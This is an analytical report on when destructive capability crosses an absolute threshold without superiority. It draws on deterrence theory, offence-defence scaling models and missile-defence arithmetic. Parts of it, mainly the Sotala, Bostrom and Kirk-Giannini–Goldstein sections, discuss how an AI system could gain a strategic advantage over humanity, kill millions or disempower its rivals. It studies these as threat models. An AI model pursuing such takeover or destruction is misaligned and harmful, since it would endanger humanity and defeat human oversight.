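# When Destructive Capability Is Enough Without Superiority

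## What absolute and relative destructive power mean

Absolute and relative destructive power differ in how much the victim's strength matters. An army that wants to capture a city needs relative power, because it must first beat the army defending it. Whether it can depends on how many defenders there are, how well they fight and how deep they have dug in. If the garrison doubled, the same attacker might fail. A small state that has lost most of a war against the city's owner can still have absolute power. Suppose its airfields are gone and its army has scattered, but it still has a few nuclear missiles that the enemy never found. It could not capture a single street, but it could destroy the whole city within the hour, even if the enemy had ten more divisions.

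The army has or lacks relative power, meaning strength compared with that of its opponents. The missiles, if there are enough of them, put the small state over an absolute threshold, a level of capability at which its holder can cause a catastrophe whatever defence the victims can feasibly mount in the period considered. Let *a* stand for the attacker's capability and *d* for the defence. Power is relative when, for every *a*, some *d* within the victim's reach stops the attack. An absolute threshold is a level *T* such that, once *a* reaches it, no *d* within the victim's reach stops the attack. Contest success functions, formulas that give an attack's expected success from what each side invests, can show how one situation turns into the other. Whether an attacker has crossed the threshold depends heavily on which defences count as within the victim's reach.

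Thomas Schelling drew a similar contrast in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He wrote that nobody believed the Soviet Union could take Chicago, but nobody doubted that it could destroy the people and buildings there. He explained that opposing strengths can cancel each other out. Two sides cannot both overcome each other by superior strength, but both can hurt each other, and the enemy's suffering does little or nothing to reduce one's own.

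He did not think the scale of the killing was new. Japan had no defence left by August 1945, and he reckoned that the United States could probably have wiped out the islands' population without nuclear weapons, given enough time and persistence, but it had to win the fighting first. Similarly, the German army of the First World War could not reach millions of French civilians until it had broken the Allied lines. Military victory was "the price of admission", and nuclear weapons let a state kill on that scale without winning first.

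The missile example assumes that the enemy never finds the missiles. If the stronger state can hit them before they are launched, its greater strength matters. Schelling gave the example of two gunfighters, either of whom can kill the other, though only the slower one dies. The small state is therefore over the threshold only if it has what strategists call a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack.

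### Decisive and major strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the related term "decisive strategic advantage" for an extreme form of relative power, superiority sufficient to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the case for racing to build human-level AI, similarly argues that a very advanced system might give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors with current AI but none over competitors only slightly behind.

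*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States might reassure countries that fear its AI. It defines a decisive strategic advantage more fully, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Anyone seeking such an advantage must also reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, and Patell and Guest think it far from clear that anyone could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is much more confident, but he uses the same threshold. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he distinguishes the nuclear situation, where both sides can destroy each other, from the ability to obliterate a rival's military power without significant casualties. So the hidden missiles deny the stronger state a decisive strategic advantage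 without giving the small state one.

Kaj Sotala argued in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019; Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024) that it is a mistake to look only at domination. An AI that set out to destroy civilisation, killed a large part of humanity and perished in the process would have dominated nobody, so by Bostrom's definition it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage. Yet it would be very odd to conclude that no catastrophe took place. Sotala therefore introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, with or without domination. He defined "catastrophic" as causing serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths. He also had a practical reason for the new term, since some defences might be good enough to stop an AI from taking over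 the world but too weak to stop it from killing on that scale.

A major strategic advantage is not the same as an absolute threshold. The term describes how much harm its holder could do, not whether more defence would take that ability away. For example, a navy that could starve a continent only because every other navy was weak would have a major strategic advantage, but would lose it once the others built ships.

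Sotala comes closer to the absolute idea with what he calls crucial capabilities. On his account, an AI could be a catastrophic risk once its offensive ability in one sufficiently destructive field, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, is enough to overcome existing defences. The usual argument about AI risk instead assumes that a system becomes better than people at nearly everything and can therefore beat them. Bostrom had already allowed for uneven skills. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his sixth chapter, lists the "superpowers" he thought would matter to an AI that wanted control of the world, including strategy and social manipulation. Sotala looked mostly at abilities for inflicting major damage, which is easier than taking control of the world.

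Causing a catastrophe may not require superhuman ability. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, his summary of the chapter, Sotala noted that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. An attacker that intends to survive may need further skills, since it might have to rebuild the infrastructure it wrecked. Those skills may be unnecessary for an attacker that does not care about surviving, or for an AI that acts before it could win.

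### Destroying, coercing and controlling

A dangerous actor can easily have the power to destroy, to coerce or to control without having the other two, though people often talk as if the three came together.

An attacker can destroy if it has the means and a way to reach its victims, but to coerce them it has to change what they choose to do. According to Schelling, the victim must know what the attacker wants. It must also believe that the harm will follow if it refuses but not if it complies, which is the problem of credible threats. A person who faces certain death whatever he does has no choice left to influence. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed, because the victim must have something to give up that it would rather lose than suffer the harm.

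The United States had vastly more destructive capacity than North Vietnam in the 1960s but failed to coerce it. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, North Vietnam ended up coercing the United States by making victory require more sacrifice than the Americans would accept. Schelling gives another example of a weaker side influencing a stronger one. The Jewish campaign in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British and came nowhere near the power to cause a catastrophe, but it created enough pain and fear to eventually influence somebody's decision. In *Contra Schelling*, Brantly Womack argues that coercion by the strongest power has lost much of its effect because more actors now have some agency and the issues between them are so entangled. If he is right, even a superior power can compel less than it could during the Cold War.

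Control means getting what one wants over the victim's resistance and then keeping it. Superior force alone achieves only what needs no cooperation, such as killing people or driving them out. Schelling thought it virtually impossible for the United States to conquer Russia and use its economy by force alone, although everybody at the time took for granted that it could destroy a large part of the country. The EA Forum entry says domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, perhaps because the dominant party would have to be safe from every existing and future attack. Yet control can also be gained with little loss of life. In the Second World War, the threat of violence was enough to make the Danes submit, so Denmark came through almost unharmed by European standards.

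Reaching an absolute threshold for destruction therefore need not be enough for coercion or control. The small state can destroy a city with its missiles, but it cannot govern anyone with them. Whether it can gain a province by threatening the city depends on whether its enemy believes it would carry out the threat.

### Three strengths of "absolute"

The main difficulty for the distinction between absolute and relative power comes from Sotala himself. He says in his summary that the level of offensive biological capability that would pose a major risk depends on the level of the world's biological defences. He also refers to existing defences in his account of crucial capabilities. If the dangerous level always changes with the defences, perhaps the thresholds we call absolute are really measures of relative power.

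The premise seems right, but the conclusion does not follow. A threshold can depend on defences and still hold against every defence within a certain range, so the argument has to be about which defences belong in that range.

On the strictest reading, destructive power is absolute only if no defence could ever work, whatever anyone invented. This can be called absolute in principle, and it is very hard to establish. Schelling was wary of the saying that nuclear weapons allow no conceivable defence, and in a footnote he quotes a speech that Winston Churchill gave in the House of Commons in November 1934. Churchill argued that the only direct defence on a great scale was the certainty of doing equal damage in return, but he wisely added "pending some new discovery". Many people between the world wars expected terror from the air to decide the next war. In Europe it did not, on Schelling's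 account because aircraft had only conventional explosives and incendiaries to carry. A forecast of irresistible attack can fail because the defence improves or because the attack does less damage than expected.

A weaker claim is that no feasible defence would work. An effective defence is conceivable, but the victims could not build, fund and maintain it within the period considered, even if they started at once. The destructive power is then absolute in practice. For example, stocked shelters within two minutes' walk of every inhabitant would save a great many people from a missile attack, but no large country that lacks them could have them in place by next spring.

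The weakest claim, that destructive power is absolute for now, means only that no defence would be ready in time. If a vaccine against a new infection takes a year to make and most of the deaths fall in the first six months, it comes too late for those victims, although a country that had prepared better might have had it in time. Sotala describes a crucial capability by reference to existing defences, which supports only this weakest claim. A stronger claim requires showing that the victims could not have had a defence ready in time even with better preparation.

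These readings cover three sets of defences, each containing the one before: those in place today, those the victims could feasibly mount, and all those that are possible. A wider set may include a defence that stops an attack nothing in the narrower set could, so the threshold *T* either rises or stays the same as the set widens.

From here on, "absolute" without qualification means absolute in practice. Almost nothing is absolute in principle, and nobody could check a claim that something was. Far too much is absolute for now. Schelling remarked that nuclear weapons can do little to defenceless people that an ice pick cannot, and by the "for now" standard an ice pick crosses an absolute threshold whenever the victims happen to be unguarded. People who may be attacked this year have good reason to care about what is ready this year, but then the claim is about their preparations as much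 as about the weapon. The drawback of the practical sense is that every threshold has to be tied to a period, because a capability can be absolute over the next two years and relative over the next twenty.

### The choice of severity bar

The threshold also depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. This report uses ten million deaths, as Sotala's chapter does, unless a source under discussion sets another figure. The small state may well fall short of that. If the city has three million inhabitants, the missiles would have to destroy four cities of that size and kill more than five in six of their people. With a single working missile, the state would have a terrible weapon but would not cross the absolute threshold.

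The collapse of a state is a different measure from ten million deaths, and either can happen without the other. A country of 1.4 billion people could lose ten million, less than one per cent of its population, and survive as a state, while a country of one million could be wiped out by one million deaths or disappear through a conquest that killed hardly anyone. The word "existential" can obscure this difference. Patell and Guest use it for threats to specific countries, and note that these might differ from threats to humanity as a whole.

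Setting the bar at human extinction instead of ten million deaths raises it about eight hundredfold and changes what a defence has to achieve. Suppose an attack kills everyone who lacks protection, and the victims can feasibly protect at most one person in a hundred. About eighty million people survive, so the attacker has not crossed an absolute threshold set at extinction. It has easily crossed one set at ten million deaths, because to keep deaths below that number the victims would have to protect all but about one person in eight hundred.

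Writers do not judge the worst outcomes by deaths alone. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), following Toby Ord, counts both an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as existential catastrophes. Such a dictatorship might kill comparatively few people. It would require keeping control against everyone who would resist, which hidden missiles alone cannot provide, however many there are.

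## When extra defence stops preventing catastrophe

Offence-defence theory, a part of international relations, compares how hard it is to attack with how hard it is to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, treat a 1978 article by Robert Jervis as its foundation. Jervis argued that states have more reason to fear one another, and more reason to strike first, when attacking is easier than defending. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, drew on the history of Europe, ancient China and the United States to argue that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Some scholars disagree and think an advantage for the attacker can help keep the peace. Whichever side is right, how these writers measured the offence-defence balance matters a good deal for absolute thresholds.

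Scholars have mostly measured the offence-defence balance as a ratio of costs. Sean Lynn-Jones (1995) gave the example of a state that must spend $3 million on its forces to beat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, which makes the balance 3:1. If that ratio is fixed, $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, and $3 billion just enough to beat $1 billion, so only relative investment matters. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) used a slightly different ratio, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory against the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this version does not assume a fixed ratio, although Glaser and Kaufmann did not draw attention to this. The ratio depends on what the defender has actually deployed, so it could change if the defender deployed more.

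If each dollar of attack takes a fixed amount of defence spending to stop, an attacker can cross an absolute threshold only if the victims can't afford enough defence. An attacker can therefore have an advantage without crossing the threshold. For example, if it takes ten dollars of defence to stop each dollar of attack, a country a thousand times richer than its attacker can still afford to keep itself safe.

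The fixed ratio is often wrong, though. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a country that builds a wall along its border. If it can afford only half the wall, the attacker goes through the gap, and the wall does very little good. If it spends twice as much, it can close the border, and the finished wall is much more than twice as hard to overcome. They think something like this happened in 1940. France had not extended the Maginot Line, its chain of eastern fortifications, to cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, the ratio of their spending would have been the same, but France might well have done better.

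### Success as a function of both investments

Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore start from a contest success function, which takes both investments as separate inputs:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is what the attacker invests, D is what the defender invests, and S is how successful the attack is. E[S] is the expected value of S, or its average over all chance outcomes. Investments can be measured in dollars, in capabilities such as armoured divisions or missiles, or in whatever each side gives up to make them. Success can be a yes or no, or an amount, such as the territory an army takes or the number of people an attack kills.

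We can then calculate the old ratio from F at a given level of defence. To do this, we fix how well the attack has to do and find the smallest A that achieves it against a given D. Garfinkel and Dafoe call D divided by that A the "ratio-for-success". We can also fix the ratio between the two sides and calculate how well the attack does, which they call "success-from-a-ratio". Either number may change as D grows. They call it offensive scaling if the number rises, because growth then favours the attacker, and defensive scaling if it falls.

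Neither number tells us whether an attacker has crossed an absolute threshold, but F lets us write the earlier definition as a formula. The formula is this report's own, not Garfinkel and Dafoe's. Let C be the level of S that counts as a catastrophe. An attacker with capability A is over an absolute threshold if

F(A, D) ≥ C for every feasible D

where "feasible" has the same practical sense as before. The threshold T is the smallest A that meets this condition.

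As long as extra defence never helps the attacker, checking the largest defence the victims could manage is enough. The attack may still reach C against that defence for two reasons. The victims may have run out of money, time or factories while each extra unit of defence was still helping, in which case a richer or better-prepared victim would have been safe. Or the benefit may have levelled off, so that expected deaths stay above C however much defence the victims add. No victim relying on that kind of defence would then be safe, and the money has to go into something else.

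If the definition uses an average, an attack that will almost certainly fail could still satisfy it, because a one per cent chance of a billion deaths averages out at ten million. When the possible outcomes are that far apart, the probability that the attack reaches C is a better measure.

### Missiles against interceptors

Garfinkel and Dafoe take a simple model of missile defence from Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress's *Combat Modeling* (2009). An attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, sharing them out evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor destroys its own missile with probability P and cannot hit any other. A missile that survives goes on to hit the target with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

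E[S] = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

The exponent D/A is the number of interceptors per missile. One interceptor misses with probability 1 − P, so all D/A of them miss with probability (1 − P)^(D/A). Multiplying this by Q gives the chance that a given missile gets through and hits, and multiplying again by A gives the expected number of hits.

Suppose Q = 0.9 and P = 0.7, with two interceptors per missile. Both interceptors miss 9 per cent of the time, so the expected number of hits is 0.81 from ten missiles and 81 from 1,000. The defence destroys 91 per cent of the missiles in both cases, because the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. If each hit destroys part of a city, the harm to the people living there depends on the number of hits.

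| Interceptors per missile | Expected hits from 10 missiles | Expected hits from 1,000 missiles | Expected hits from 1,000 missiles if the defender fails to track 5% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 270 | 302 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 81 | 122 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 24 | 68 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 7.3 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 2.2 | 47 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.66 | 46 |

To keep expected hits below one, the defender needs two interceptors per missile against ten missiles, or 20 in total. Against 1,000 missiles it needs six per missile, or 6,000. So when the attacker builds a hundred times as many missiles, the defender must build three hundred times as many interceptors. In general, the number per missile must exceed ln(QA) / ln(1/(1 − P)). With these values, each additional interceptor per missile lets the defender handle an arsenal about 3.3 times as large.

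This can reverse the cost balance without any change in technology. Suppose an interceptor costs a fifth as much as a missile. Stopping all but one of ten missiles costs the defender 40 per cent of what the attacker spent, but stopping all but one of 1,000 costs 120 per cent. Applying the cost ratio from the small attack to the large one would therefore give the wrong answer about which side has to spend more.

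Garfinkel and Dafoe classify missile defence as a case of purely offensive scaling for this reason, since the number of hits grows in direct proportion to the size of the contest when the ratio stays fixed. (Their printed formula for this omits a division by the ratio, but the growth is proportional either way.)

The formula can also be used to calculate an absolute threshold. Suppose that each hit kills half a million people, so that twenty hits make a catastrophe, and that the victims could build at most 3,000 interceptors in the period considered. Against 750 missiles, they have four interceptors per missile and can expect between five and six hits. Against 1,000 missiles, they have three per missile and can expect 24 hits. Expected hits reach twenty at 943 missiles if the victims spread the interceptors as evenly as whole numbers allow. Doubling the interceptors to 6,000 would raise this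 threshold by about 72%, to 1,621 missiles.

This threshold exists only because the victims run out of interceptors. For any fixed number of missiles, the expected number of hits in the formula shrinks towards zero as D grows, so a victim with unlimited interceptors could stop any arsenal. This suspicious result comes from an assumption about how interceptors fail.

### Failures that interceptors have in common

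The formula multiplies the chances of a miss together, which is correct only if the failures are independent, so that after one interceptor misses, the next still has its full 70 per cent chance of a hit. This assumption may be reasonable when the cause is a faulty motor in one interceptor, but not when the radar never detected the missile, because then every interceptor fails.

Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, separates the two kinds of failure. He writes the probability that the defence destroys a given warhead as

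K = P(track) · [1 − (1 − k)^n]

where k is the chance that a single shot succeeds and n is the number of shots. P(track) is the chance that nothing goes wrong that would spoil every shot at that warhead. The defender might fail to detect or track the warhead, mistake it for a decoy, or fail to pass the tracking data to the interceptors. More shots push the part in square brackets towards one, but they do nothing for P(track). Wilkening concludes that a defender cannot improve its defence without limit just by adding interceptors.

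Suppose P(track) is 0.95 and everything else is as before. The last column of the table gives the result for 1,000 missiles. The first few interceptors still help a lot. After that, the expected number of hits levels off at about 45, however many interceptors the defender adds. This is because 50 missiles have nothing fired at them, and nine in ten of those hit.

The threshold now exists however much the victims spend on interceptors. If twenty hits make a catastrophe, an attacker can cause one with 445 missiles even if the victims have unlimited interceptors. Better tracking would raise the threshold to 2,223 missiles, five times as many, if P(track) reached 0.99. Wilkening thought that optimists about new sensors could expect a P(track) above 0.95, and perhaps above 0.99, against simple missiles, but he stressed that the enemy's countermeasures might lower it.

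Wilkening's formula allows for failures that spoil every shot at one warhead, but he still treats the warheads as independent. A failure could also affect all of them at once. If the tracking system as a whole works 95 per cent of the time and otherwise misses everything, the average with six interceptors per missile is still about 46 hits from 1,000 missiles. But the defender can expect less than one hit nineteen times in twenty, and 900 hits one time in twenty. The attacker is almost sure to get at least twenty hits if tracking failures are separate, but has about a one in twenty chance if the whole system fails together. The definition based on averages does not distinguish between these cases, so the probability of reaching C matters as well.

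Decoys make tracking harder still. If the defender cannot tell 90 decoys from ten warheads, it has to fire at all 100 objects, which takes 200 interceptors instead of 20 at two per object. If it fires only at objects that look very much like warheads, it will ignore some real ones, but firing at anything doubtful wastes interceptors on decoys. Wilkening notes that a defender with little information about the enemy's warheads may have to accept the waste. He adds that each shot may be less effective when the defender fires many at once, because its radar cannot guide so many interceptors at the same time. So P may fall as D rises.

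P is also easy to overestimate before a war. Wilkening reports that designers expected about 0.80 to 0.85 for new interceptors, but that the Patriot interceptors used in the 1991 Gulf War apparently achieved between 0.09 and 0.25, and possibly less. With P at 0.25 instead of 0.7, two interceptors per missile would leave about five expected hits from ten missiles, and bringing that number below one would take 80 interceptors.

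Wilkening counts the defence as successful only if no warhead gets through. If the defence destroys each of W warheads with probability K, independently of the others, it destroys them all with probability K^W. At K = 0.99, it stops all of ten warheads about nine times in ten, but all of 1,000 warheads only about once in 23,000 attacks. A victim that can survive a few hits is in a much better position, so the same defence can be excellent or useless depending on C.

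### When the defender can finish the job

In other contests extra defence eventually wins outright. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and without any tendency to find the same ones. The defender repairs what it finds. The attacker's expected number of zero days is

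E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed the number that exist. The second is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them.

If N is 10 and both sides make the same effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days at effort 1, because it finds one flaw and the defender has probably found a different one. At effort 5 it can expect 2.5, the maximum. At effort 9 it can expect 0.9 again, and at effort 10 it has none, because the defender has found and repaired every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive, because growing effort on both sides helps the attacker first and the defender later.

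The last unit of defence can determine whether a catastrophe is possible. Suppose one zero day is enough to cause one. If the victims can feasibly find only nine of the ten flaws, an attacker that finds all ten is certain to have the one they missed, so it has crossed an absolute threshold. If they can also find the tenth, no attacker can cross the threshold, however hard it searches. In the missile formula, by contrast, the last interceptor improves the defence only a little, as did the one before it.

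Extra spending on defence may achieve very little while most flaws remain unfound. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten at random, the attacker can expect 9.9 of its ten to be unknown to the defender. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders seldom find the same flaws as attackers, so searching for flaws does little to stop attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the most sophisticated analysis so far supports him, though not conclusively, on how rarely the two sides find the same flaws. Their model supports his conclusion for the early phase, but not once defenders find most of the flaws.

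Defending real software is harder than in the model, because programmers add new flaws, the defender does not know how many remain, and a repair protects nobody until people install it. But the defender gains if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which could well happen if they use similar automated tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would win decisively if it could find the great majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared. Whether it can is an empirical question that the formula does not settle.

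Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion works in a similar way. The defender spreads its forces evenly along a front because it does not know where the attack will come. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, but can fit only so many troops and vehicles into one place before they get in each other's way. The model has ten points, each of which can hold at most one unit of force, and assumes that the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker puts all of it at one point, where the defender has a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, the defender has half a unit at every point, and no attackers get through because they can bring at most one unit against it.

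At that level even an attacker with unlimited forces would fail, because it has no room to deploy them. In the model, a victim that can field five units therefore faces no absolute threshold. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the Normandy landings of 1944 as a partial illustration. The Allies kept the Germans uncertain about where they would land, which forced the German army to spread out. But congestion on Sword Beach suggests the Allied force there was close to the largest that could usefully land. With far larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible beach more easily.

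### Why missiles are different

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling, though it might also occur without them. They treat every attack as an attempt to get through one or more openings, such as points on a front, flaws in a program or paths to a ship.

- **Local defence superiority:** an attacker gets almost nothing through an opening that the defender has covered as fully as possible.
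- **Defensive saturation:** above some level of investment, the defender covers every opening that fully.
- **Aggregative success:** the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it achieves almost nothing at each opening, but a success at even one opening counts.
- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one opening where the defender's coverage is much thinner than its own.

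Gap exploitation explains why growth helps the attacker at first. The other three conditions make the defence win at scale. If full coverage works everywhere, no part of the attack can succeed once the defender has covered everything.

Missile defence meets most of the conditions on this list. A missile that an interceptor destroys does not reach its target, so the defence is locally superior. The total number of hits is the sum of the hits along each path, and there are gaps to exploit because interceptors miss. Defensive saturation is the difficult condition, because covering every path to a ship would require something like a solid wall of interceptors around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would interfere with or destroy one another. A real ship could not carry or launch nearly enough interceptors anyway.

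The cases also differ more generally in whether the attacker can enlarge the defender's task. The attacker does not decide how many flaws the defender's software contains or how long the defender's border is, so the defender can hope to finish the task however much the attacker invests. With missiles, the attacker can enlarge the task by spending more, because every launch gives the defender another object to hit. Saturation then becomes possible only if the defender can protect the target itself against any number of arriving missiles.

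Swarms of armed drones may fall in between. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan (2017) imagined millions of cheap drones attacking an aircraft carrier and its escorts. A defender could respond with drones of its own. Garfinkel and Dafoe think these have a better chance than interceptors of filling the space around a target, because they can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several enemies in turn. They call eventual saturation plausible but far from certain. They leave pathogen attacks to later work. In those attacks, one infection that slips through a gap can lead to many more.

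Even where saturation is possible in theory, an absolute threshold could remain. The victims might be unable to reach saturation within the period considered, or the "almost nothing" that still gets through might be too much. A leak of one missile in a thousand is close to zero by most military standards, but if the attacker has 20,000 missiles and each one that gets through kills half a million people, that leak kills 10 million.

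New technology can change this by creating a new kind of attack or by altering F for an old one. It can also simply let both sides invest more under the same F, an effect Garfinkel and Dafoe think people have paid too little attention to. This effect matters most where copies are cheap, as with software and small robots. If a contest shows OD-scaling, moderate growth in investment may create an absolute threshold and further growth may remove it. If it scales like missile defence, growth in investment on both sides only makes the victims' position worse.

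### Time to attack and time to defend

So far we have assumed that the defence is ready when the attack comes. In practice, a victim may have the resources for an adequate defence but finish it too late. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this problem in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*. They examine whether the first advanced AI system that could attack its rivals would end up as the only one left. They define an attack as anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet mounted a defence.

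The model uses four lengths of time. Attack time (AT) is how long a system takes to plan and carry out an attack once it is able to, and defence time (DT) is the same for a defence. Lag time (LT) is how far the second system's development starts behind the first's. Takeoff time (TT) is how long each system takes to develop from its beginning to the point where it can plan an attack or a defence. The earliest attack comes TT + AT after the first system starts. The earliest defence comes LT + TT + DT after the same moment. The attack therefore succeeds if

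AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time cancels out in this model, but only if both systems take equally long to develop. It then makes no difference whether development takes a month or ten years.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe their model as a very simple contest success function, which equals one if the attack is ready first and zero otherwise. The model assumes that a defence always works once it is finished and not before. It has one round and no bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that the model suits a conflict between AI systems and people, because humans have no natural equivalent of lag or takeoff time and because such a conflict would probably look more like a conventional war. But the comparison of finishing dates does not depend on who the two sides are. For an ordinary attacker and victim, the lag can be the time between starting work on the attack and starting work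 on the defence.

Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare (AT), the defence takes nine (DT), and the victims start four months after the attacker (LT). The attack is ready in month 6 and the defence in month 13, so for seven months the attacker can strike victims who have no working defence. This gap, LT + DT − AT, can be called the window of exposure.

Starting at the same time as the attacker would shorten the window to three months but not close it, because the defence simply takes longer to build. The victims need a lead. If the defender starts first, an attack succeeds only if

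LT + AT < DT

where LT is now the attacker's lag. With a lead of two months, the attack is ready in month 8, counting from when the defender started, and the defence in month 9, so a window of one month remains. With a lead of three months they finish together. With four, the defence is ready a month before the attack and the window has closed. In general the lead has to be at least DT − AT. A victim that cannot start early could try to build faster instead, but with its original lag of four months it would have to cut the defence time from nine months to two.

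Because nobody is likely to know these times exactly, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving each a probability distribution. In one of their examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, attack time 30 and defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The defence is ready on average 12 units before the attack, and the attacker's probability of winning is about 0.003. If the average lag were 27 units and nothing else changed, that probability would be 0.5, even though the defence would still take only 3 units on average once started.

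An all-or-nothing defence suits some cases better than others. Interceptors, for example, are built a few at a time, and the finished ones can be used before the rest are ready. Suppose the victims in the earlier missile example can build 250 a month. After one year they have 3,000 interceptors and the threshold is 943 missiles. After two years they have 6,000 and the threshold is 1,621. An attacker with 1,200 missiles is therefore above the threshold after one year, when the victims can expect 63 hits, and below it after two, when they can expect fewer than three. But that is true only if the attacker stops building. If it doubles its arsenal to 2,400 missiles in the second year, the victims can expect 126 hits, twice as many as a year earlier, even though they have also doubled their interceptors.

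The timing model also gives very different results for destruction and domination when there are many possible victims. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the more rivals an AI system has, the harder it is to defeat them all. The attacker must be ready before each rival finishes its defence, and it may have to divide its resources between the attacks. To cause a catastrophe, it may need to be ready before just one rival finishes. If twenty countries of fifty million people each prepare a defence and nineteen finish in time, the attacker has failed to dominate all twenty, but it can still kill ten million people in the country that was late.

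## Nuclear second strike and deterrence without superiority

A country that cannot finish a defence in time may still prevent an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer for it. The American strategist Bernard Brodie made this idea central to *The Absolute Weapon*, a collection of essays he edited in 1946. He wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from then on it had to be to avert them. He also saw that numbers would matter less. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country's whole economy, a side with 6,000 would have little advantage over a side with 2,000.

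According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Brodie and his co-authors thought neither the Americans nor the Russians could feel even reasonably safe unless an atomic attack by one was certain to bring a devastating counterattack by the other. Brodie therefore thought the first step was to guarantee that the country could still retaliate after an attack. During the 1950s many people lost sight of this and assumed that two nuclear-armed sides would deter each other more or less automatically.

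Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, corrected them in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959). He and his colleagues had studied American bomber bases a few years earlier and concluded that a surprise attack could destroy much of the force on the ground. Deterrence therefore depends on how many bombs a country could still deliver after such an attack, far more than on how many it owned before. A large but exposed force may even invite an attack, because the enemy gains so much by going first. Wohlstetter listed what a retaliating force must do: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to strike back, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and other civil defence.

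Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz, two American political scientists, asked what follows once both sides can retaliate after a first strike. Their answer is known as the theory of the nuclear revolution. Jervis argued in "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter" (1979) and in later books that a state with a larger arsenal cannot use the surplus to protect itself, because its cities are just as exposed as they would be if the two arsenals were equal. Waltz held that comparing forces becomes pointless when neither side can count on disarming the other. A government that expects to lose most of its cities in a war gains little comfort from knowing that the enemy would lose even more.

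The superpowers did not act as if they believed this. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), puts their combined production during the Cold War at over 100,000 nuclear weapons. Jervis and Waltz thought the governments were making a mistake. Their critics think the governments understood that a secure second-strike force may not stay secure. Both views can be right about different periods, because the theory is conditional. Under it, relative numbers stop mattering *if* enough weapons are sure to survive and reach their targets, and relative strength may well determine whether they do.

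### From warheads owned to warheads arriving

The hurdles multiply. If a state owns *N* warheads, a fraction *s* survives the first strike, a fraction *r* of the survivors works, and a fraction *p* of those penetrates the defences, then

expected arrivals = N · s · r · p

Suppose the state has 300 warheads and the enemy's first strike destroys 90 per cent of them, leaving 30. If 80 per cent of these are reliable, 24 launch successfully, and if the enemy intercepts half of those, 12 arrive. The reliability figure is realistic. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) took it from published values for the American Trident II missile. The destruction and interception rates are only illustrations.

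The enemy has won every stage of this exchange by a wide margin and still loses parts of up to twelve cities. The last hurdle, how vulnerable the cities are, determines whether that is a catastrophe by the ten-million standard. Twelve warheads kill six million people at half a million deaths each, or twelve million at a million each.

To do better, the enemy can try to destroy more of the arsenal before launch. With reliability and interception unchanged, each surviving warhead has a 40 per cent chance of arriving, so expected arrivals are 120*s*. They fall below one only if the first strike destroys more than 99.1 per cent of the arsenal, which in whole warheads means at least 298 of the 300. The threshold is about 92 per cent for an arsenal of 30 and about 99.92 per cent for one of 3,000.

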